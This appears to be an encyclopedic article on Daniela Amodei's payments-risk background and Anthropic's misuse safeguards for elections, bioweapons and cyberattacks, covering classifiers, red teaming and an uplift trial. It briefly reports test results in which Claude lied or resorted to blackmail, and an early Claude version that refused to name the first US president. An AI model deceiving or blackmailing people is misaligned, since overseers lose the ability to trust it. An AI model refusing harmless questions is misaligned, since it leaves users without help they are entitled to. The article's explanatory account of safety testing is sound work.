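# Daniela Amodei on AI misuse, trust and safety, and election integrity

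## Her risk work at Stripe and her view of trust and safety

Daniela Amodei is president and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Before she worked in AI, she led risk operations at Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses. She later became vice president of safety and policy at OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT. Stripe and Anthropic both sell a general-purpose service to very large numbers of customers, a few of whom want to misuse it. Misuse of a payment service is usually fraud, but misuse of an AI model can also include election deception or getting help with a weapon.

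Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a bad purpose, as distinct from harm caused by the system's own faults. Trust and safety is the work of writing a service's rules, detecting abuse and acting against the accounts responsible. Amodei has talked about both in interviews since at least 2022, usually briefly. Anthropic has published much more on them than she has, mostly in posts without her name, so her views should be kept separate from the company's rules.

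### From Stripe to Anthropic

Amodei graduated in 2009 with a literature degree. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published, she told a Stanford business school audience that she had worked in global health, then on a congressional campaign and on Capitol Hill, before joining Stripe when it had about 40 employees. The Org's career profile, *Daniela Amodei*, dates the move to 2013. She managed recruiting and later risk operations, according to the introduction to her February 2024 talk at Stanford, Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). She says she helped Stripe grow to about 1,500 people. The Org lists her risk job under "Core Operations, User Policy, and Underwriting", with three teams and 26 people.

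She moved to OpenAI in 2018 and managed people and research engineering teams there before taking the safety and policy post. At the start of 2021 she founded Anthropic with six former OpenAI colleagues, including her brother Dario, now the chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), she runs daily operations and the commercial side, while he sets vision, strategy, research and policy. Her title alone therefore does not show that she wrote Anthropic's rules on misuse.

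### How a payments risk team works

A shopper whose goods never arrive can dispute the charge and get the money back. The seller should cover that refund, but Sarah Rende, Stripe's head of product risk and strategy, explained in Stripe's conference session *Your platform is evolving. Is your risk strategy?* that the payments company often has to pay if the seller has vanished or gone bankrupt. Rende was describing Stripe's recent practice, which may differ from what Amodei's teams did, but the main tasks match those named in Amodei's old job title.

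User policy comes first, and it determines which businesses may use the service. Lyon's *Why some businesses aren’t allowed* (2016) explains Stripe's thinking during Amodei's years there. The company wanted to make as few judgements about its customers as it could ("The world doesn’t need more gatekeepers"), but financial services come with restrictions. Today, under its *Prohibited and Restricted Businesses List*, Stripe refuses sellers of adult content, for example, and monitors the businesses it accepts.

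Underwriting is the decision whether to take on a customer, and on what terms. The team finds out who is behind the business and checks that it can legally sell its goods in the countries concerned. Stripe may also hold back a percentage of a customer's payments as a reserve against future losses, which even honest customers can cause. Rende gave the example of an event organiser who sells tickets and then goes out of business before the event. The ticket holders still want refunds, even though nobody has committed fraud.

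Fraud detection starts once the account is live. Stripe watches payment volumes, refunds and disputes, and a sudden spike in refunds can push an account into the highest risk category. Amit Sagiv, who heads payments at the website builder Wix, warned in the same session against looking for one decisive data point. Sagiv said fixed rules and statistical models both work up to a point, but fraudsters spend all day planning how to get round them.

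People then review what the systems find. In one recent case, alerts about prepaid cards rose sharply, and Stripe's investigators traced the activity to hundreds of accounts. The culprits were using AI to open accounts and move money before Stripe's systems could react. Engineers, data scientists and investigators blocked more than 10,000 cards, reported 650 accounts to law enforcement and built alerts to find similar accounts.

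The last step is action against the account, which can end in closure. Under its *Unacceptable Risk Policy*, Stripe tells the user what action it is taking and, where an appeal is possible, how to appeal. In an appeal, the user can supply information that Stripe lacked. Stripe also carries out a formal review at the end of a 120-day period.

Rende called this a balancing act. A team loses money and trust if it is too lenient, but keeps honest businesses from getting started if it is too strict.

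### Why flagged accounts need human review

Detection at this scale depends on classifiers, automated systems that sort requests or accounts into categories such as allowed and suspect. Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from Stripe or Anthropic.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 0.1% of them are bad. A classifier catches 90% of the bad accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

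| | Bad accounts | Good accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. A company that automatically closed every flagged account would remove eleven honest customers for each bad one.

Catching more of the bad accounts barely changes this. Even if the classifier caught every one, only 1,000 of its 10,990 flags, or 9%, would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of good accounts instead of 1%, it would flag 999 of them, and nearly half of all flags would be right. Until a classifier is that precise, people have to review the flagged accounts, and its main use is to cut the number they review from a million to about eleven thousand.

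A second detector can catch accounts that the first one misses. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with both siblings, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario argued that two unrelated methods that each catch 90% of bad outcomes together let only 1% through. He was talking about harmful behaviour by AI models, but the same arithmetic applies here, and the missed accounts in the example fall from 100 to 10. However, if a flag from either detector counts, and their false alarms are also unrelated, the number of good accounts flagged nearly doubles, to about 19,880.

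Human reviewers also bring knowledge that the data may lack. Vered Raviv-Schwarz, president of Guesty, which makes software for short-term rentals, gave an example in the Stripe session. Disputed charges jump in hurricane areas during hurricane season because real guests want to cancel without paying a penalty, but the jump could look like a wave of stolen cards.

### From payments to AI

Payments risk and trust and safety are related fields. Stripe's *Fraud Strategist* job listing lists experience with "payments, risk, or trust & safety" as a preferred qualification. AI companies also face a version of the fraud problem that payments companies have long had. In reporting on Stripe's annual conference, Axios (2026) noted that free trials and fake accounts are a bigger business risk for AI companies than they were for traditional software companies, because every answer from a model costs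 money to compute.

Anthropic's counterpart to Stripe's user policy is its usage policy, the published rules on what people may use Claude for, which was called the Acceptable Use Policy until 2024. Stripe's list mostly covers kinds of business. Amodei said in February 2024 that Anthropic decided "not by the business but by the use case", so that one institution might be allowed to use Claude to process staff records but not to work on weapons. This makes the rules harder to enforce, because checking who a customer is doesn't establish what the customer is doing.

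Detection may also be harder. When a cheated cardholder disputes a charge, the payments company eventually learns that it misjudged the seller. Someone who receives a persuasive fake message often can't tell whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which one, so they have no obvious company to complain to.

Partly for that reason, a lot of the work happens before release. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it break its rules. In the 2022 podcast, Amodei said that much depends on who does the testing. Anthropic's own scientists asked the model how it would take over the world, as in the board game Risk, while contractors asked it what poison would kill a neighbour's dog. She called both outcomes terrible and concluded that testers need varied backgrounds, because each group thinks of dangers that the other would not. In WIRED's December 2025 interview *Teaching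 AI to Think Responsibly*, she compared red teaming to the crash tests from which carmakers learn to build airbags and seatbelts, but said it would never catch every case.

A hallucination, by contrast, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. It is a fault of the system and can happen when the user means no harm. Amodei said in 2022 that a model could repeatedly defend a wrong answer without intending to deceive anyone. By February 2024, customers' top request about model quality was fewer hallucinations, and she said that getting to zero was really hard. In 2026 she was still telling students that Claude is sometimes wrong and that they should check medical answers with a professional.

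Amodei also said in the same February 2024 talk that many customers used Claude to detect harmful content so that people would not have to look through it. A model used this way has to read and recognise upsetting material, which an extremely cautious model might refuse to process.

### "Radical responsibility"

When her Stanford interviewer asked in 2026 what AI safety means, Amodei acknowledged that the term had become overloaded. To Anthropic, she said, it means "taking a form of radical responsibility for the technology that we’re developing". She said this covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber warfare, user wellness, child safety, misinformation and election integrity.

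That definition is much broader than misuse. In elections, someone who has Claude write a hundred fake local news stories is misusing it, but a voter who asks for a registration deadline and gets the wrong date has run into a hallucination. Amodei's phrase covers both, which seems right for a company that could cause either kind of harm. But "radical responsibility" is also a vague phrase that describes an attitude, and outsiders would need published rules and test results to judge whether Anthropic lives up to it.

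She said of the work, "This is not something new that we [Anthropic] invented," and credited earlier safety and security teams at other large technology companies, without naming any.

Her main comparison was with social media. She said the people who built those companies did not set out to cause eating disorders among teenage girls. They chose metrics and built for fast growth, and nobody had yet seen products spread on such a scale. She concluded that developers should try to think through in advance how a product could go wrong. She admitted that the comparison is a little unfair, since AI companies have the advantage of learning from someone else's mistakes.

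The comparison supports foresight better than it supports any particular defence against misuse, because Amodei described eating disorders as a side effect of chasing growth and mentioned no malicious users. The comparison could also apply to Anthropic, which wants to grow quickly too. Amodei responded that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are averse to risk and do not want a model that hallucinates or produces harmful outputs. She said that safety and commercial interest were entirely aligned until recently, and that the tension now is about time, because customers want new models before Anthropic is confident that they are safe.

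This argument is persuasive for hallucinations, which hurt the paying customer directly, but weaker for misuse. A bank that buys Claude has good reason to care about the answers its own staff get, but much less reason to care whether a stranger uses Claude to harm a third party. To prevent that kind of harm, Anthropic has to act on its own initiative or under outside pressure. Amodei does favour some outside pressure. In the same interview she called for "sensible regulation" and for companies to work with regulators, arguing that companies see every day how people try to abuse the technology.

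### Did Stripe shape this view?

Amodei may have brought this outlook from Stripe, where she was head of payments risk, but her two relevant remarks in the 2022 podcast are not about catching bad accounts. The clearest is about regulation. She said that at Stripe she was "painfully aware every day of just how many checks and balances" applied to a financial company, and that it amazed her that AI, with its potential reach, remained largely unregulated. Later in the conversation she said that Stripe had shown her how much impact a relatively small number of people in technology can have, for good or ill.

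In February 2024 a student asked her how Stripe had prepared her to lead, and she talked about growth. She had helped Stripe expand and then joined OpenAI, so at Anthropic she felt that "this is the third time I'm watching the movie", and she knew that 300 people need different processes from 30. Each year she writes a document telling staff what to expect from the company's growth. In 2026 she credited Stripe with getting her used to working with engineers.

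Other interviews offer little evidence that she connected her risk work at Stripe to trust and safety. WIRED's Steven Levy introduced her in 2025 as Stripe's former head of risk operations, but his first question was about the future of liberal arts graduates, and she answered that. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* (January 2026), she discussed how people might abuse AI but did not mention Stripe. The episode description of Grit's *#177 President & Co-Founder Anthropic, Daniela Amodei* (2024) lists both Stripe and the lessons of social media as topics, but it does not show that she connected them. She also gave an interview to Stripe itself in 2023. The points Buteau drew from it in *Lessons from Daniela Amodei* concern Anthropic's founding and customers' wish for safe models, not her old risk job, though a summary could easily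 leave out a passing remark.

No known statement by Amodei traces her view of AI misuse to her fraud work at Stripe, though it is reasonable to infer a link. She told the 2024 Stanford audience about an early version of Claude so cautious that it would decline to name the first US president and offer a link to a harm prevention website instead. The payments team had a similar problem with excessive strictness, and someone who had spent years on it would probably recognise it in a model. But anybody who trains a model to refuse harmful requests faces the same trade-off, whether or not they have worked in payments.

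## Anthropic's usage policy and the elections of 2024

Amodei gave her Stanford talk on 14 February 2024, two days before Anthropic published its first post about that year's elections. A student asked whether the company would work with the US Department of Defense, and how it could reconcile that with doing no harm in a war. She answered with her rule of judging the use rather than the business, except for businesses that Anthropic could not work with at all. According to Stanford eCorner's transcript, she said the policy ruled out "things like military applications, for weapons".

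Her summary was a little broader than the written rules. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, banned designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. It also banned businesses from using Claude for battlefield management, but it does not use the word "military".

Anthropic has loosened the rule since then. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. By February 2026 the armed forces were using Claude for operational planning, though not for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Dario Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on those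 two limits, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September, a month after another court struck down a parallel one.

Exceptions for particular agencies complicate the principle that Amodei described, because the same request can be acceptable from one customer and forbidden to another.

She also told the Stanford audience that Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims can conflict. A perfectly harmless model is possible, she said, but it would not be very helpful. Anthropic tries to improve on all three, but the right balance depends on the application. A teaching tool for children aged five to eight might give up some helpfulness to be safer. She said Claude had the lowest hallucination rate on the market, and she wanted the next version to hedge more when it did not know an answer. She was talking about business customers, but hallucination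 also affects voters who ask a chatbot where to vote.

Amodei did not mention elections in the talk, and no known statement of hers from 2024 specifically addresses them. The description of her Grit podcast interview, released two days earlier, doesn't list elections as a topic, but it only briefly summarizes a conversation of nearly three hours. Anthropic announced its election measures in posts with no named author.

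### A ban on all campaigning

In July 2023, Anthropic began preparing for 2024, when over half the world's population would vote. The company said in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that it was being cautious because generative AI was still new. It prohibited the use of Claude for political campaigning and lobbying. For example, candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns.

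In May 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy, effective 6 June, and renamed it the Usage Policy. Its summary for users, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, covers high-risk uses and disclosure but does not mention elections, although the election rules changed considerably. The campaigning ban had been one entry in the 2023 text's list of things that businesses could not do, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) gives the ban its own section and applies it to every user.

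The new section forbids using Claude to promote a candidate, party or political issue, to ask for votes or donations, or to lobby officials. It also forbids targeting voting machines, obstructing vote counting, spreading false information about how to vote and discouraging people from voting. A separate section on misinformation covers fake personas and conspiracy theories about particular groups.

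This broad ban was probably easier to enforce than a narrow one, because a reviewer who saw Claude drafting a campaign letter did not have to find out whether the letter was true. But it also prohibited a council candidate from getting help with an honest leaflet. Anthropic loosened the ban in 2025 after users complained that it hindered legitimate political writing, according to *Usage policy update* (2025).

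### How Anthropic enforced the policy

By February 2024 Anthropic had trained classifiers to detect misinformation and influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. It gave more detail in June in *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024). One of its tools was a version of Claude, given extra training, that checked users' prompts and Claude's answers against the usage policy in real time. The result could lead to an automatic or manual response. Anthropic regularly retrained this classifier as the policy changed.

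A user who broke the rules would normally get a warning, and Anthropic suspended accounts only in extreme cases. When misuse is rare, most flagged users are innocent, so people reviewed suspensions carefully to avoid punishing them.

Many people use Claude through products that other companies build on it, which makes enforcement harder. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (October 2024) lists audits of how these companies were using the model. Other customers used Claude through cloud services run by Amazon and Google, and Anthropic worked with Amazon and Google to detect election abuse there.

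### Wrong answers about voting

Anthropic worked with outside specialists to look for both misuse and wrong answers to honest voters, a form of red teaming it called Policy Vulnerability Testing. One of the specialists was Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism.

Anthropic and the specialists first chose a subject, such as voting procedures. The specialists then asked Claude questions about it, repeating each one several times. They began with questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts, and moved on to deliberate attempts to make Claude break the rules. They compared its answers with the correct ones and with the policy, then met Anthropic's staff to decide what to fix. The first round on voting procedures found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes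 gave wrong or outdated registration rules. Anthropic identified about ten remedies.

This kind of testing is slow, so Anthropic also had a language model write hundreds more questions in the same style. Anthropic checked 64 of more than 700 questions about European elections and found 89% of them generally relevant. It argued that the large number of questions compensated for the noise. This is only partly right, because adding questions reduces random error but not the share of questions that are irrelevant.

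Anthropic published results for two of its remedies. It added the date when Claude's training data ended to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and reported a 47.2% improvement in how often Claude mentioned the date when it should. It also rewarded Claude during training for referring people to authoritative sources, and reported a 10.4% improvement. The first test was better designed because it included the same model with and without the new instruction. The second compared Claude 3 Opus with the older Claude 2, two models that differed in many other ways.

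The most visible safeguard was a pop-up on the Claude website. When a classifier detected that a US user was asking for voting information, the pop-up offered a link to TurboVote, a service run by the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. Anthropic explained that it did not train Claude often enough to keep up with particular elections, and that hallucinations on this subject would be unacceptable. In May Anthropic added a similar link to the European Parliament's election website for users in the EU.

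In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts to rate five models' answers to 26 questions. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) reported that most raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Claude was wrong nearly half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was wrong about one time in five, while the models from Google, Meta and Mistral were each wrong more than 60% of the time.

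When asked where to vote in one part of Los Angeles, Claude suggested looking around the neighbourhood for election signs. Like three other models, it also answered that voter registration in Nevada closes weeks before the election, although the state lets people register on election day. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, took part in the test and said that people who relied on such an answer close to election day would never have voted.

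Each model gave only 26 answers, so a single answer changes the error rate by almost four percentage points, and Angwin and colleagues did not claim that their sample was representative. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so the public chatbots might have done better or worse. Anthropic told them that its pop-up would not appear in the developer interface. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the Claude website, but the pop-up's absence was also a gap in the safeguard, because voters may use Claude through another company's app without knowing it.

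About a month later, reporters tested the website itself for Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, asking the free version of Claude six questions they had already shared with Anthropic. Claude never suggested TurboVote. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed the feature. Claude now correctly stated that Nevada allows registration on election day, but it also linked to a Nevada voters' website that did not exist. Anthropic had promised the pop-up within a few weeks, so it was not very late, but users had no way to tell that it wasn't working.

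That summer France called a snap election. Claude's training data ended in April 2024, so it could not give the new date. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), the company responded by stating the cutoff date more clearly in the system prompt and in the election banner shown to users. This could warn voters that an answer might be out of date, but they still had to look up the correct answer.

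### Deepfakes and the industry accord

Claude could produce only text in 2024, so nobody could use it to fake a candidate's face or voice. Anthropic listed this among its election safeguards. Text can still do harm, because someone could use Claude to write a script for another company's voice-cloning tool.

On 16 February, the day of its first election post, Anthropic signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections with 19 other technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to roll out new features for combating election misinformation* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the others. The signatories promised to act against AI-generated media that faked or altered the appearance, voice or actions of candidates and election officials. Anthropic probably had less to do under the accord than companies whose models made images, audio or video.

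Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, questioned how much AI had changed political deception. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 apparently aimed to improve the material rather than mislead voters. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out typed messages.

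Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. For instance, a human impersonator could have recorded the call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. They argued that spreading a falsehood is much harder than making one, and that the people who believe it mostly agree with its message already. Cheaper production therefore changes little, because the extra falsehoods compete for the same audience's attention.

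The cost comparison is persuasive for a single recording, but less so for an operation that needs thousands of different fake comments, because hiring people to write them would cost far more. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand still applies, since a larger supply of comments does not create people willing to believe them. But the database can't show how common such operations were. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that it might be missing many entries, and fake text is probably especially likely to be missing because it is hard to recognise. Their review is therefore weaker evidence about a text-only model like Claude than about tools that fake voices and video.

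### Anthropic's results

In December 2024 Anthropic reported that elections had accounted for less than 0.5% of all use of Claude, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. It studied election conversations with Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into general topics. In about two-thirds of election conversations during the week of the US election, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, including voting patterns and current events.

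Anthropic had also carried out more than a dozen rounds of Policy Vulnerability Testing. It tested Claude before elections in countries including India, South Africa and Mexico, and checked its responses to misinformation every day during the US election period. It took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators.

This is a small number for a service with users around the world, and it may mean there was little misuse, but it includes only the misuse that Anthropic detected. If each action concerned a different violator and Anthropic caught half of all violators, there were about 200 in total. If it caught one in twenty, there were about 2,000. The December post gives no estimate of the detection rate. Anthropic could produce one by having people check a random sample of conversations that its classifiers had not flagged.

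The number of actions also doesn't measure harm, since a banned user might have written one leaflet or a thousand fake comments.

Another reason Anthropic gave for thinking the risk was low is that a conversation with Claude involves one user, whereas a social media feed can show a false post to millions. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the main obstacle for people who spread falsehoods. But users can copy Claude's text onto social media, where Anthropic can see much less of what happens to it.

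Most of the violations Anthropic found involved political campaigning. The ban covered all campaigning, even honest work, so some of the 100 or so actions may have been against people who were not trying to deceive anyone. By 2026, Anthropic counted requests to create campaign content as legitimate in its election tests, according to *Election safeguards update*.

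## Fraud, biological weapons and cyberattacks, 2023 to 2026

Amodei once led a team that dealt with payment fraud, but she has made no known statement about people using AI for scams. She also did not mention fraud when she listed AI safety concerns in the interview McDowell published, though she was speaking off the cuff, so the omission may mean little.

Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it gathers intelligence on people who use its platforms for fraud, malware and influence operations. It monitors all its models for misuse and decides case by case whether to act against an account. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the usage policy and to research on AI's effects on society.

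This split reflects the size of the worst case. A filter that misses one scam in ten is still useful because it stops the other nine. To explain why weapons are different, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Banning the account afterwards can't remedy harm on that scale, so Anthropic has to judge the danger before it releases a model.

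### A rule for every customer

In February 2024, an interviewer asked Amodei how Claude should adapt to people from different cultures. Amodei answered that Anthropic could, over time, let some customers change the documents that shape Claude's values, depending on their country or company. But she said "Claude can't help people create weapons" wherever a customer uses it, according to Stanford eCorner's transcript. By "can't" she meant that Anthropic trains the model to refuse, not that the model lacks the knowledge.

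She also said that the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, explained how the company would measure particular risks and what it would do if it feared that a model would cause harm. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its legal form. She said that if Anthropic did not know that a hypothetical "Claude 7" was as safe as it wanted, it would not release the model yet, and that its legal form would give it some protection from shareholder lawsuits.

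The original policy was stricter than she described. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

### How Anthropic measures uplift

To apply such a policy, Anthropic has to know how dangerous a model is. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something dangerous, compared with other available tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group that does the same task without the model.

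Written tests of biological knowledge are cheaper, but they have become less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows AI systems quickly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests. Once every new model beats the experts on a test, it can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled trial, described in the model's system card, the technical report published with it. Outside contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.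 Uplift is the average score with Claude divided by the average without it.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was clearly below 2.8×.

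The higher threshold was impossible to reach in this trial because the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. The lower threshold corresponded to an average score of about 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's result.

That is a small margin for such small groups. The ± figures probably show how much individual participants varied. If so, with about nine people per group, the true uplift from Opus 4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6× to 3.5×. That range supports Anthropic's decision to be cautious, but it also means the trial could not have settled the question.

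Making a weapon also takes much more than a good written plan. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic acknowledged that a text-based trial leaves out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. In 2024 it had run a small laboratory pilot with eight people doing basic biology. Those who had Claude did no better than those who had only the internet, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. The tasks may instead have been too easy to show any benefit from Claude. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study.

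The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic ran another trial for Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on that model's system card, the control group averaged 0.27 out of 1 and the best Mythos group 0.68. The uplift was again about 2.5×, although the two trials may have differed in difficulty. Participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

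### What ASL-3 added

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. Kaplan told TIME, "We’re not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

Under the previous standard, ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected the models against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes new classifiers that read both the user's prompts and Claude's answers in real time, and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also monitors for people who have got past the classifiers, and pays outside researchers who report weaknesses. It introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with the weights could run Claude without any of the other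 protections.

Anthropic deliberately kept ASL-3 narrow, concentrating on weapons that could cause something like a pandemic, partly because broader blocking would make Claude less useful than its rivals. ASL-3 was not designed to stop fraud or election deception, and Kaplan said Anthropic was not trying to block every possible misuse even in biology.

Critics questioned how firmly Anthropic had kept to its policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its May 2025 policy had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had done some of the work, since it described a preliminary ASL-4 threat in the Opus 4 system card, but it had also rewritten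 the promise before it reached ASL-3.

Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand, having previously excluded only those working for a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The change may have been reasonable, since a skilled employee is very hard to stop, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the standard. As Perrigo pointed out, the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has complied.

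### The policy now in force

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It keeps the ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold concerns well-resourced teams developing new weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic plans to apply equally strong protections to a wider range of uses.

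The larger change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

A pause by one company does little about weapons that people could build with another company's model. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic tries to address this by promising to follow the stricter recommendations when it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing so too. Outsiders would find that condition hard to check.

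No known statement by Amodei addresses the uplift trial, the ASL-3 decision or the rewritten policy.

### Crash tests and attackers

Amodei discussed testing in December 2025, when Steven Levy asked her at a WIRED event whether Anthropic should slow down. Levy had in mind experiments in which Claude lied or resorted to blackmail. She compared publishing those results to a carmaker publishing what happened to a crash-test dummy, and Levy objected, "But the car didn't throw the dummy." According to WIRED's transcript, Amodei then extended the comparison to people who abuse the models. She conceded that red teaming would not catch every case but said more testing beforehand made a crash less likely.

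The comparison works well for accidents but less well for misuse, because people trying to misuse a model look for its weakest point, unlike the wall in a crash test. A safeguard that passes every test in May could fail in June after somebody finds a new way around it, so the testing can never end. Anthropic appears to accept this. In October 2026, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of building an automated red-teaming system at least as good as its outside testers at finding weaknesses in its biology safeguards.

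Her concession also matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others, because missing a few cases of spam is tolerable, but missing a single attempt to make a pandemic weapon could be catastrophic.

### Scientists or attackers?

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. It described five cases, according to McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (2026). The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application for research on altering a virus, and another was studying bird flu. Over 30 days Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts that might be a concern.

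Anthropic said that the people in the five cases were working scientists and that it could not be certain whether they intended harm. It did not name their countries or institutions, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. Vaccine researchers and weapon makers may ask many of the same questions, as Tom's Guide explained in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A single request can look harmless even when the whole project is dangerous, so a reviewer has to look at the pattern of requests.

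Anthropic judged that sensitive research combined with concealment justified closing the accounts. Concealment is suspicious, but it can have innocent explanations. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it. A scientist whose legitimate questions keep triggering a classifier may start describing the work more vaguely. Anthropic could reasonably close the accounts anyway, since these users had broken its rules, but the closures are weak evidence that anybody was building a weapon.

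The cases also differ from Anthropic's 2025 trial, which measured how much Claude helps non-specialists. The users in these cases already had laboratories and training, so they resemble the expert teams in the policy's second threshold more closely than the novices in the first.

Anthropic responded partly by strengthening its latest models' safeguards against biological research that could also be used for weapons, as AP's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reported. These safeguards will inevitably block some honest research too.

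Verifying scientists is one way to reduce that problem. In October 2024 Anthropic announced plans to vet organisations that needed looser safeguards, based on how trustworthy they were and whether their work was beneficial. The current scaling policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. It offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2, to biomedical and cybersecurity organisations that apply for it.

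This resembles underwriting at a payments company. Verification can show that an applicant is a real virologist at a real institute, but not what the virologist intends, and the people in Anthropic's five cases were real scientists too. It also doesn't help honest researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve. Its main benefit is giving other honest scientists an alternative to hiding their work, which would make concealment a better warning sign.

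### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

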